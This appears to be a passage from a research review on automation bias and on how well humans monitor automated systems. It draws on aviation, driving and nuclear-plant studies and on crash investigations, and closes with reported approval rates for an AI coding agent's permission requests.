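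These experiments do not settle whether it helps to answer before seeing the advice. Kahn and colleagues had every participant answer first, while Vicente and Matute showed every participant the advice along with the sample. Kahn's participants followed less wrong advice, but identifying aircraft and counting cells are different tasks, so the two studies' rates should not be ranked against each other. A proper test would randomly assign people to one order or the other and count wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately.

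### Explanations

Explaining why a system gave its advice does not reliably reduce over-reliance on it. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance, others in which explanations increased it, and a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues that found explanations had no significant effect on the performance of people working with AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias among clinicians and sometimes raise trust in wrong recommendations.

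In the hotel-review experiment, explanations made people less likely to reject correct advice, but no less likely to accept wrong advice, which may explain why the average effect is so small. An explanation helps people catch errors if it lets them check the advice quickly, for example by pointing to the table row a figure came from.

### Accountability and a second person

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested whether airline pilots in simulated flights would check automation more carefully if they had to answer for their decisions. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors.

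Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, so this correlation does not show that a sense of accountability prevents errors. The researchers also looked for it only after the planned comparison had shown no difference. The published summary does not report whether the pilots who felt accountable rejected more correct information.

In Skitka's experiment with 144 students, pairs made about as many omission and commission errors as people working alone. Both members of a pair were responsible for watching the gauges and map, but the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to solve. Someone whose only job was to check the aid might have caught more of its errors.

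## Professionals in simulators and on test tracks

Many of the experiments on monitoring and advice tested students or online workers on tasks they had just learned. Airline pilots and control-room crews train for years on their equipment and have much more to lose, so they may catch errors that a student would miss. In a simulator, researchers can give professionals a realistic job and still control when something goes wrong.

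### What airline pilots watch

The experiment by Sarter and colleagues, in which only 4 of 20 pilots corrected an autopilot mode in time, was part of a broader study of how pilots monitor automation. All 20 had experience with the Boeing 747-400, and each flew a one-hour scenario while the researchers tracked their eye movements.

*What's it doing now* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the set-up of what appears to be the same study. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines flew from San Francisco to Los Angeles, using real airline checklists and taking instructions from air traffic control. Changes of runway, altitude and speed forced them to reset the automation. The researchers also altered the mode displays three times to see whether the pilots noticed.

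The pilots watched basic flight readings far more than the displays showing how the automation was set up. They often did not check that a mode they had selected was active, or notice when the automation changed mode by itself. In other cases, they looked at the mode display but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft. Sarter and colleagues attributed these failures partly to displays that showed too little and partly to gaps in the pilots' understanding of complex modes.

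Pilots have some reason to concentrate on readings such as speed and altitude, since a wrong mode eventually affects them, but this means they notice the error late. For example, a pilot who ignores the mode display learns that the aircraft will not descend only when it fails to do so.

The study had no group of novices, so it does not show how much experience helped. It also could not show what a normal crew would have caught, because the pilot in the other seat was playing an experimenter's role. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, notes that researchers have mostly studied individual pilots at the controls and rarely crews. If two pilots each had an independent 20 percent chance of correcting the mode, the crew would correct it 36 percent of the time (1 − 0.8²). The gain would be smaller if the pilots shared gaps in their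 knowledge.

### Knowing a procedure and using it

Surprise can impair pilots' responses even after they notice a problem. Landman and colleagues tested 20 airline pilots shortly after they had practised recovering from eight simulated upsets, including four stalls. The pilots still followed the stall procedure much less closely when the stall came without warning.

| Step in the recovery | Pilots who did it when expecting the stall | Pilots who did it when surprised |
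|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the automatic throttle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Begin by lowering the nose | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Lower the nose promptly and avoid further stall warnings | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Use the trim to help lower the nose | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Fourteen pilots completed fewer steps when surprised, and none completed more. One said that he had a different "mental image" of the task and "had to switch", which is close to what the sensemaking account predicts. All 20 still recovered without approaching the aircraft's safety limits. The pilots also skipped many steps when they knew the stall was coming. Landman and colleagues acknowledge that the practice was too short to make them proficient and that fully trained pilots might cope better with surprise.

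Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, tried to separate the effects of surprise and startle. In a motion simulator of a light twin-engined aircraft, 26 professional pilots each flew eight short scenarios alone. As they flew, they listened to digits and clicked a button once for odd numbers and twice for even ones. Slower clicks suggested that flying was taking up more of their attention.

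The pilots responded 49 milliseconds more slowly for each extra point of startle on a five-point scale (95 percent confidence interval about 15 to 83). Surprise had no detectable effect, with an estimate of 2 milliseconds per point and an interval that rules out a slowdown of more than about 26 milliseconds.

The pilots' performance depended more on what they had to do than on how startled or surprised they felt. After an engine failure, they responded 257 milliseconds more slowly than during a normal take-off, even after adjustment for startle and surprise, and their accuracy was 25 percentage points lower. A lightning strike was the most startling event but required no action, and the pilots responded on average about as fast as during a normal take-off.

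These results are compatible with those of the stall experiment, because the clicking task measured how much attention pilots had to spare, while the stall experiment measured whether they followed a procedure. Pilots with more flying hours slowed down less (a correlation of −0.60), perhaps because flying the aircraft took less of their attention. Both experiments show how professionals respond to an obvious problem. Neither included a hidden automation error of the kind the 747 pilots missed, so they do not show how often professionals notice such errors.

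### Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel

Some cars monitor whether the driver is looking at the road and holding the wheel. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues tested whether drivers who do both will step in when necessary. In three test-track experiments, 106 drivers supervised highly reliable automation for 30 minutes. The car in front then moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the driver had to intervene.

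Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. The researchers also tried explicit instructions about the system's limits and the drivers' duty to supervise it. Yet 21 of 76 drivers (28 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 19 to 39 percent) crashed while looking at the object.

A camera that tracked only where drivers looked would have classified all 21 as attentive. It can detect a driver who is reading a phone, but not one who watches an obstacle approach and expects the car to brake. More frequent reminders to look at the road would not help the second driver. Victor and colleagues conclude that designers should either avoid relying on the driver or make the driver's role completely clear.

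The drivers' expectation was understandable, since the car had handled everything for half an hour. A driver who has been told that the system has limits cannot tell from that whether it will handle a particular obstacle. The crashes are consistent with both over-trust and a wrong frame, and probing drivers' expectations could help distinguish the two.

A driving-simulator experiment, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, also suggests that automation can delay drivers' response to a hazard even when it doesn't delay their first look at it. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise. The paper reports one isolated difference, possibly due to chance, in how soon drivers first looked at a hazard. But when a hazard developed, drivers using the automation made their first manoeuvre later than those driving manually, and had less time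 left before a collision.

Part of this delay may be deliberate, because a supervising driver can wait to see whether the car will brake. But at 100 km/h, the car travels about 28 metres for every second the driver waits.

In *Do you trust me*, the car did react to the hazard. An experimenter simulated the automation from the rear seat of a real vehicle, and after a couple of hours on public roads the car steered around a suddenly revealed obstacle. Most participants did not intervene. The paper interprets this as trust, but it did not measure trust with a questionnaire, and people who were too surprised to react would also have done nothing. Inaction was harmless here but caused crashes on the test track, so it is weak evidence of whether a driver has judged the situation correctly.

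In *Highly automated driving*, the simulated car displayed an alert and played an audio prompt when it could not handle a situation. The driver then had eight seconds to take back control by pressing a pedal, turning the wheel or pushing a button. Like other takeover experiments with an alarm, this one did not test whether drivers would notice a hazard without an alert.

### More automation and harder falls

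Designers also have to choose the degree of automation, which is how much of the sensing, deciding and acting the system does for the person. The lumberjack effect is an influential claim that more automation helps while it works but does more harm when it fails. It is named after the saying "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall".

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, illustrate the claim with a system that helps surgeons navigate during an operation. As long as it works, a highly automated version should make surgeons faster and more accurate and reduce their workload. If it makes an error, their performance should suffer more than it would after an error by a less automated one. The proposed reason is that they have lost more situation awareness.

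Onnasch, Wickens and others combined 18 studies in a 2014 meta-analysis. Each study varied the degree of automation and measured performance on the automated task, as well as situation awareness before a failure, performance after an unexpected failure, or both. With more automation, people performed better in routine conditions and had a lower workload, but they had less situation awareness and performed worse after a failure.

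Even if this holds everywhere, designers should not necessarily automate less. Suppose more automation saves 1 minute each time it works and adds 200 minutes each time it fails. It saves time overall if it fails in fewer than 1 in 201 cases, or about 0.5 percent. Designers therefore need to know the size of both effects and the failure rate.

The meta-analysis contains little evidence about professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), point out that only 4 of the 18 studies included anyone other than students, and one of the four tested military personnel on a task outside their expertise. More automation significantly improved routine performance in a study of airline pilots, significantly worsened it in the study of military personnel, and made no significant difference in the other two. Three of the four studies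 measured situation awareness, and none of the three found a significant change.

However, these null results are weaker evidence than they seem. The meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each study by whether they differed significantly, so it counted a study too small to detect a difference as showing none. One of the four studies had only six participants, and another had three per condition. In both, performance tended to be worse with more automation, although the differences could have been due to chance.

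### The control-room experiment

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the claim with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the control room and the plant's behaviour. Eight crews worked under four conditions. A computerised procedure system did none of the work in the first condition and progressively more in the others.

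In each scenario, the crew tested the plant's pressure-relief valves, and one stuck open. The crew was supposed to close the block valve in the same line. A further disturbance and then an automatic reactor shutdown made the stuck valve a problem again. Crews had to find the solution while dealing with other faults, and some never did.

The crews' measured situation awareness increased with automation, while their workload and their handling of the stuck valve did not change detectably. If the lumberjack claim were true here, crews with more automation should have had less awareness and handled the fault worse.

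Wickens and colleagues gave five reasons why this was not a proper test. The first was that the valve stuck while the procedure system kept working and gave no bad advice. In a proper test, that system would become unavailable or mislead the crew, for example by recommending a wrong step. A support system that keeps working may well help a crew deal with a broken valve, and a more automated one may help more.

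They also objected to the awareness measure. After each scenario, operators rated the importance of eight plant readings, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of experts. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The researchers later argued that the stuck valve was a recurring problem, so the operators did not have to recall an isolated event. That addresses the concern about memory, but importance ratings still don't show whether operators knew the state of the plant.

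The operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased, and Wickens and colleagues thought these ratings deserved more weight. The researchers replied that unfamiliarity with the new system or a dislike of automation could have produced the same ratings. Both explanations are possible. The ratings are a warning from people who know the job, but they do not show that anyone's performance got worse.

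Another objection was that eight crews per condition may have been too few. In a simple comparison of two conditions, eight crews give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if its average size is about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the differences between conditions. In their reply, *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning added data from two more test scenarios and again found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). They put the statistical power of this analysis at 94 percent. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but the analysis could still have missed an effect smaller than the one assumed in the power calculation.

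Finally, Wickens and colleagues pointed out that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether automation helped when everything went well or how that benefit compared with any later harm. This criticism is valid, but it does not explain why the predicted harm failed to appear.

A later critic pointed out that every scenario involved a stuck valve, so after the first one the crews probably expected another fault. The researchers had randomised the order of the conditions, which prevents this from systematically favouring one degree of automation, but the crews would still have been less surprised by the fourth stuck valve than by the first.

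### What counts as an automation failure

Skraaning and Jamieson took up the argument about the valve in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024). They argued that researchers define automation failure either too narrowly or too broadly, and proposed a taxonomy with three categories of failure and a separate one for human and organisational slips. The grounding of the Royal Majesty included elements of all four categories.

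| Category | What goes wrong | Example from the Royal Majesty |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary failure | Part of the automation breaks or stops working | The cable to the GPS antenna came loose |
| Systemic failure | Equipment, logic and automated functions interact badly | The position alarm compared two estimates based on the same inputs |
| Human-automation interaction breakdown | The design makes the automation hard to understand or work with | Two small abbreviations were the only lasting sign of the change to dead reckoning |
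| Human and organisational slips | People make mistakes, or their organisation has not prepared them | The second officer had learned the system in routine conditions |

Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, doubts that researchers need a single classification and suggests overlapping labels instead of exclusive categories. For example, an operator may be unfamiliar with a system because the training was poor or because the interface made it hard to learn on the job. Chiou also warns that the phrase "automation failure" can lead investigators to blame the technology and "human performance challenges" can lead them to blame the operator, while both can draw attention away from the organisation.

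van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, propose a classification based on how automation works. It may fail to carry out a basic function because a sensor or motor breaks, or it may follow its rules in a situation that its designers did not foresee. It may also coordinate badly with people, or interfere with other automation. They use the MCAS software on the Boeing 737 MAX to show the limits of rules. A faulty sensor could indicate a stall throughout an otherwise normal climb, and a person who understood flight would suspect the sensor, but MCAS could only check whether its conditions for pushing the nose down were met.

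The 2024 article drew 15 published commentaries. None argued that the failures typically used in experiments are representative of real work. One commentary sorted 93 failures from driving research into the taxonomy and found that 82 involved unexpected or hidden modes and only two were systemic failures. This finding also contradicted Skraaning and Jamieson's suggestion that experiments almost always used a sudden, unexplained loss of function.

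Experiments also tend to make failures occur at random, so participants can learn how often a system fails but not when. According to another commentary, real systems in aviation and defence become more or less reliable as conditions change, and experienced operators learn to predict when they will need to step in. Laboratory experiments may therefore underestimate experts by removing these patterns.

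Critics noted that nobody had shown that people respond differently to different categories of failure. The categories may help researchers design more varied experiments, but they do not yet predict which failures operators will miss. Skraaning and Jamieson have begun testing systemic failures in nuclear simulations.

### How much of the dispute is settled

Wickens and colleagues are right that the control-room experiment did not test a support system that misleads its users. But a definition of automation failure that excludes every fault in the surrounding equipment is too narrow. The Royal Majesty's GPS receiver worked as designed after its antenna cable came loose, but the resulting position was still wrong. One critic of the control-room study shared the other four objections but rejected this one, because many real automation failures begin with a fault in the surrounding equipment.

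The more useful distinction may be between automation that stops when something goes wrong and automation that keeps running. When the valve stuck open in the simulator, the procedure system could not move to the next step, which alerted the crew to a problem, whereas the GPS receiver kept supplying plausible positions. If more automation does harm by reducing situation awareness, the harm should be greatest when the system keeps running, but the control-room experiment did not test this.

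The two sides also disagree about what a contrary result would prove. Jamieson and Skraaning treat the lumberjack claim as a universal prediction, so they count its failure in realistic settings heavily against it. Defenders read it as a claim about probabilities, which a few exceptions cannot refute. That reading is fair, but a probabilistic claim gives designers little guidance unless somebody estimates how large the effect is and when it occurs.

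Studies of students doing laboratory tasks provide reasonable support for the trade-off, but it remains unproven for professionals doing realistic tasks. The control-room result is a good reason not to assume that a penalty found in the laboratory applies to a nuclear plant, but it is too uncertain to show that there is no penalty. One commentator suggested reanalysing such studies with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect and no effect. This would help distinguish evidence that automation did no harm from a lack of evidence.

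A better test would have the procedure system show a wrong valve position without any alert, at several degrees of automation. The researchers would also measure routine performance and ask the crew about the state of the plant during the work. Each crew could face only one truly unexpected failure, so comparing four degrees of automation with 20 crews each would take 80 crews, or 240 licensed operators at three per crew.

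## What pilots report and what accident investigations find

Simulator studies show how professionals respond to surprises that researchers have arranged, but not how often surprises happen on ordinary flights. *Automation surprise* (de Boer and Hurts, 2017) surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots to estimate that frequency. Accident investigations cover the rare cases in which operators stepped in too late, wrongly or not at all.

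### Three surprises a year

The questionnaire asked pilots about the last time they exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" Asking about the latest surprise gives pilots less freedom to pick the most dramatic one. One pilot described how an aircraft can turn back towards the start of an approach if the crew reprogram the approach while flying it. The pilot knew why this happened but was still surprised for a fraction of a second.

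Pilots had about three automation surprises a year on average, or roughly one in every 110 flights at their typical rate of 28 flights a month. Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex flight-control modes, and during duty periods of more than eight hours.

In 90 percent of these surprises, the aircraft did not enter an undesired state, such as a wrong speed or altitude, and only one pilot reported damage to the aircraft. If one surprise in ten leads to an undesired state, a pilot with three surprises a year will have such an event about once in three years. That matches the estimate in *Models of Automation Surprise* of how often a pilot has a surprise serious enough to report. De Boer and Hurts estimate that this happens once every one to three years.

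Avi-Go's *Automation Surprise* describes a smaller survey by Joris Field that found a similar rate. The 145 airline pilots in it averaged two episodes of confusion about the automation's mode each year. Both figures depend on pilots' memories, and pilots who responded may have had more surprises than those who didn't.

### What the survey can say about causes

De Boer and Dekker concluded from the Dutch answers that the sensemaking model fitted better than the attention model on all three points they tested, but each point is less decisive than they suggest.

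They argue first that surprises reduce pilots' trust in the automation less than the attention model predicts. After their latest surprise, 59 percent of pilots reported no change in trust, and only 9 percent chose the upper half of a scale that ran up to "much less trust". But a pilot who knows why the aircraft turned back has not seen it fail. Experienced pilots may also have had dozens of surprises already, in which case their trust probably allows for another. And 41 percent did report some loss of trust.

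Of the pilots surveyed, 89 percent said they had noticed the surprise themselves, while 7 percent credited an alerting system and 5 percent the other pilot. De Boer and Dekker expected inattentive pilots to need more help than this. However, pilots can report only the surprises they eventually became aware of. Suppose the automation does something unexpected 100 times. Pilots notice 25 of these unaided, alarms or colleagues reveal 3, and nobody notices the other 72. In a survey, the pilots would report that they had noticed 25 of 28 surprises, or 89 percent, by themselves, although they had noticed only 25 of the 100 that occurred.

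The small share of pilots who said a colleague noticed the problem is also suspicious. When one of two pilots spots a problem first, the other should remember that a colleague spotted it, so the two answers should be about equally common. Yet pilots named themselves about 18 times as often as their colleagues. Sometimes both notice at once, or only one is surprised, which may explain part of the gap, but some pilots probably took credit for a colleague's discovery or forgot times when they needed help. De Boer and Dekker acknowledge that selective memory or a wish to protect self-esteem could have affected the answers, though they consider this slightly far-fetched.

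No pilot in the survey said that air traffic control had discovered the surprise, but this does happen. Avi-Go describes a Thai Airways flight in 2011 that descended too low on its approach to Melbourne. Controllers noticed and told the crew to abandon the landing, and the pilots took about a minute to begin climbing. Australian investigators concluded that the captain had probably experienced an automation surprise.

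Pilots chose the causes of their surprises from a list. They could tick several, and gave 315 reasons for 180 surprises. De Boer and Dekker report that only 12 percent mentioned complacency or too much trust, compared with 63 percent for system malfunction, although the two percentages have different denominators.

| Cause | Mentions | Share of 315 reasons | Share of 180 surprises |
|---|---|---|---|
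| System malfunction | about 113 | 36% | 63% |
| Too much trust or complacency | 38 | 12% | 21% |
| Lack of situation awareness | 25 | 8% | 14% |

Pilots therefore named over-trust or complacency in about one surprise in five. The paper also gives 19 percent for lack of knowledge about the aircraft's systems and 24 percent for wrong manual input, but it doesn't make clear what these are percentages of. If they are shares of surprises, as the 63 percent is, pilots blamed over-trust slightly more often than lack of knowledge. If they are shares of reasons, the five causes account for about 312 of the 315 reasons, leaving three for the other five options on the form. The first reading seems more likely, and it weakens the case for sensemaking.

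In a separate question, pilots rated how often each cause plays a part in surprises generally, on a scale from 1 to 6. Lack of knowledge averaged 3.1 and over-trust 2.9, a small difference in the direction De Boer and Dekker expected.

Their argument depends most on how they interpret "system malfunction". They reason that aviation systems rarely break, so a pilot who reports a malfunction has usually misunderstood a system that was working as designed. This is plausible in many cases, but "lack of knowledge" was also on the list, and far fewer pilots ticked it. A pilot who wrongly blames the equipment could also have been inattentive. If the reported malfunctions were real, they support neither model.

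The paper's significance tests do not distinguish between the two models either. They show that pilots did not spread their answers evenly over the options, but neither model predicted an even spread. The survey is good evidence that surprises are common and usually harmless. It is compatible with sensemaking but does not rule out inattention. Researchers could run a stronger test by using flight recordings to find moments when the automation departed from the crew's plan, including those the crew never noticed, and then asking the pilots what they had expected.

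### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Unlike the Royal Majesty's GPS, the autopilot clearly signalled that it had stopped working, but the crew struggled to understand why and to fly the aircraft afterwards.

Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The computers detected that the airspeed readings disagreed and disconnected the autopilot, then the automatic thrust. They also switched to a control mode without the usual stall protection. The captain was resting, so two co-pilots had to take over at 35,000 feet, at night and in slight turbulence. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed.

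The pilots noticed within seconds that they had lost their speed readings. But they received no message that the computers had found the speeds inconsistent, and neither called for the unreliable airspeed procedure. Neither had practised that procedure or manual flying at high altitude. An alert about the change of altitude sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the main stall warning began.

The stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. The investigators suggested several reasons. The warning had come on briefly at the start, which may have made it seem false. The aircraft was shaking, which pilots had learned to associate with flying too fast as well as with stalling. The flight director, guidance bars on the main display, had reappeared and at times pointed nose-up. If the pilot was following them, he was making a commission error.

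The stall warning's design made the situation harder to understand. The warning stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then rejected the data that triggered it. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was the right response, the speed readings became valid and the warning sounded again. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, when the aircraft was already falling at about 10,000 feet per minute, and he did not identify the stall either.

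The crew had 4 minutes and 23 seconds between the autopilot disconnecting and the impact, but the aircraft left the conditions in which it could fly normally within the first minute. The investigators listed the pilots' control inputs and their failure to recognise the stall among the events that led to the crash. They attributed those events to a lack of training, unclear displays, and poor use of earlier reports of the same problem.

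### The Uber test car in Tempe

One night in March 2018, an Uber test car with one operator on board struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the final seconds from the car's data and camera footage.

| Seconds before impact | What the car's system did | Where the operator was looking |
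|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected the pedestrian but classified her as a vehicle | Down, at the centre console |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Reclassified her repeatedly as an unknown object, a vehicle or a bicycle, and predicted no collision | Down |
| 1.5 | Found an object partly in its lane and planned to steer around it | Down |
| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency, but held back braking for one second | Down, then at the road from about 1 second |
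| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | At the road |
| 0.02 | Continued until the operator took the steering wheel | At the road |

The car detected the woman from about 110 metres away. But each time the system reclassified her, it discarded its record of her movement, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It was not designed to account for pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk.

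Uber deliberately added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The system used that second to verify the hazard while the operator had a chance to take over, but it gave no alert when the delay began. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in collision warning and emergency braking. An operator could therefore learn of the danger in time only by watching the road.

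In the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, the operator spent 34 percent of her time looking down towards the bottom of the console, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, she said that she had been monitoring the self-driving system's interface and had not been using her phones. But the final report concluded that her personal phone had distracted her throughout the trip.

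The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency. Fortune (2019) reported that, less than five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the operators in each car from two to one.

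### Hands-free driving in San Antonio

Nearly six years later, a Ford Mustang Mach-E running BlueCruise, a hands-free Level 2 system, hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford was travelling at about 75 mph. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) found no sign that the Ford or its driver had braked or steered to avoid the collision.

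Above 65 mph, the Ford's cruise control was not designed to slow down for a stationary vehicle, again because of concern about false alarms. The owner's manual did not specifically mention this limit. The car also had automatic emergency braking, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems of this kind to react to a stationary vehicle in such conditions. A driver could therefore have seen the car brake for slower traffic many times without learning that it might not brake for a stationary vehicle at high speed.

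A camera on the steering column recorded where the driver was looking. In the last five seconds, he glanced at the road three times, totalling no more than 0.4 seconds, and otherwise looked mostly at the central screen. He had been following directions to a charging station. At that speed the car covered about 167 metres in five seconds, and he was watching the road for at most about 13 of those metres.

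The monitoring system nevertheless classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence, and gave no alert. It counted a driver as distracted only after he looked away continuously for more than five seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. A driver who alternated between looking away for five seconds and at the road for 0.2 seconds could spend 96 percent of the time looking away without an alert. The NTSB recommended that Ford's system also detect short distractions that add up over time.

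It is unclear how long the Honda was visible. A car in front of the Ford changed lanes quickly to avoid the Honda, so the Ford's driver may have had an open view of it only just before the crash, as in the test-track experiments where the car ahead moved aside. The module that should have saved images from the forward camera recorded nothing about the crash, possibly because it lost power. According to The Republic, a driver who avoided the Honda told investigators that its tail lights and hazard lights were not working. However, a photograph taken after the crash shows one hazard light on.

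The NTSB gave the probable cause as the driver's distraction, "stemming from overreliance" on the hands-free system, and listed the car's failure to detect the Honda as a contributing factor. The gaze data show that he was not watching the road, but they do not show why, since drivers also look at navigation screens when they steer for themselves. Comparing his glances with and without BlueCruise on similar roads would have given better evidence of whether the automation had changed his behaviour.

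### Errors that leave no record

The Dutch survey includes only the surprises that pilots noticed, and accident files consist mainly of cases in which operators failed to prevent harm, so neither can be used to calculate the share of errors that operators catch. If the operators of one fleet caught 9,990 of 10,000 dangerous errors and those of another caught 10 of 20, each fleet would have ten accidents on file, even though the first group caught 99.9 percent of errors and the second caught half.

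Uber's records listed 37 crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting the death in Tempe. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. A list of crashes cannot show how often operators took over in time to prevent one, or whether the Tempe operator was unusual. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. If other operators also looked down for a third of the time, the habit was dangerous but far more common than one death suggests.

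Even the count of accidents may be incomplete. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when its staff saw the driver's post on an owners' forum. The NTSB found that manufacturers differed in how they learned of such crashes and how many they reported, and concluded that the US regulator's data were probably incomplete.

The Air France investigators had a partial comparison in 17 other events in which crews had met similar conditions. Those crews rarely used the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and many who heard a stall warning thought it did not fit the situation. So the co-pilots' failure to apply the procedure, and perhaps their disbelief in the warning, were fairly typical. Without these other cases, the investigators could easily have treated both as peculiar to one crew.

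Seventeen events are too few to estimate how often such a failure ends in a crash. They also include only reports and flights that came to the investigators' attention, and many incidents go unreported.

### Why the cues look obvious afterwards

Someone reading an accident report knows which signal mattered. A reader can pick out 54 seconds of stall warning in an account of Air France 447, but the co-pilots heard it among other alerts, while their airspeed readings were unreliable and the guidance bars seemed to contradict it. Because of hindsight bias, people who know the outcome overestimate how easily those involved could have foreseen it.

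Investigators can reduce this bias by reconstructing what the displays showed at each moment and by asking whether another competent operator would have acted differently. The Air France investigators asked that question explicitly. In San Antonio, the driver who changed lanes provides some evidence that a person could see the Honda in time, but does not show how many others would have done so, especially after a long period of hands-free driving.

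The finding that an attentive operator could have avoided or reduced the harm in Tempe shows that there was probably enough time to react, but not that looking up would have been enough. Like the test-track drivers who crashed while looking straight at the obstacle, the Tempe operator might have watched the road and still expected the car to respond, although her job was to expect errors.

Hindsight can also make a company's choices look worse than they were. Unnecessary emergency braking can cause crashes too, though Uber's decision to delay braking seems reckless once someone has died. Uber should be judged on whether it assessed that trade-off with the information it had and provided an adequate safeguard. The NTSB's criticism is stronger here because Uber relied on the operator as that safeguard but did not warn her when the delay began.

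### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies technology, argued that when an automated system fails, people blame the nearest human, even if that person had limited control over what happened. In her analogy, the operator can absorb the blame and protect the technology and the company behind it, as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Air France 447 was one of her main examples.

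The first part of the argument is that automation spreads control among designers, managers and operators, but the public and the law still look for a person at the controls. The second is that the operator's mistake is easy to see because it comes last, while a decision about software or staffing may have come years earlier and involved many people.

The legal outcome of the Tempe crash fits this argument well. Uber had designed the delay, switched off Volvo's safety systems and removed the second operator, but prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

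The courts have moved toward holding Airbus and Air France, rather than the pilots, responsible for the crash of Air France 447. Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports that a lower court acquitted both companies in 2023 because it found some imprudence but no indisputable causal link to the crash. In May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted them of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum. According to Airways, the court held them "solely and entirely responsible" and said they could have prevented the accident by acting sooner on probe icing and inadequate pilot training.

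The conviction is not final. Airbus announced an appeal to the Court of Cassation in *AF447 Flight* (2026) and noted that the judgment contradicted the prosecutors' submissions. The verdict still shows that blame need not stay with the operator, although it came 17 years after the crash. It also goes further than the safety investigation, which listed the pilots' actions among the events that led to the accident. A court can hold a company entirely responsible in law even when other people's actions contributed.

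The strength of Elish's argument therefore depends on the case, and there are good reasons to hold some operators responsible. The Tempe operator had accepted a job watching for errors. The NTSB found that fatigue, impairment and lack of knowledge about the system had played no part. The woman crossing the road had no say in the test and depended on someone doing that job.

Holding operators responsible can also make them check more carefully, because the prospect of punishment gives a reason to watch even to those who would otherwise lose nothing in an accident. Excusing every operator because automation encourages inattention would remove this reason. In the other crash the NTSB investigated alongside San Antonio, a BlueCruise driver in Philadelphia had been drinking, was probably using a phone, and was travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. Two people died. The Republic reported in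 March 2026 that the driver faced charges of homicide while driving under the influence, with no trial date set.

However, punishment can only influence what a person can control. It may persuade an operator to put a phone away, but it cannot help anyone respond to an alert that sounds 0.2 seconds before impact, or recognise a limit that the manual leaves out. The threat of prosecution may also discourage operators from reporting their own near misses, and investigators need those reports to learn how often people catch errors.

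The operator and Uber can both be held responsible. Uber could have kept a second operator, warned the first one earlier, and checked the recordings from inside its cars for signs of distraction. Those measures would have protected the public even when the operator's attention failed, and a company should plan for that risk when it pays someone to watch a system that rarely needs help.

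## Records and trials of AI in live use

Accident files leave out most of the errors that operators catch. Software usage logs can fill part of this gap, because they record every request and answer when a coding agent asks permission before it acts. However, the logs don't show which requests were dangerous.

### Approving 97 percent of requests

Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users by default for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of these requests, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97 percent. Anthropic warns of *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

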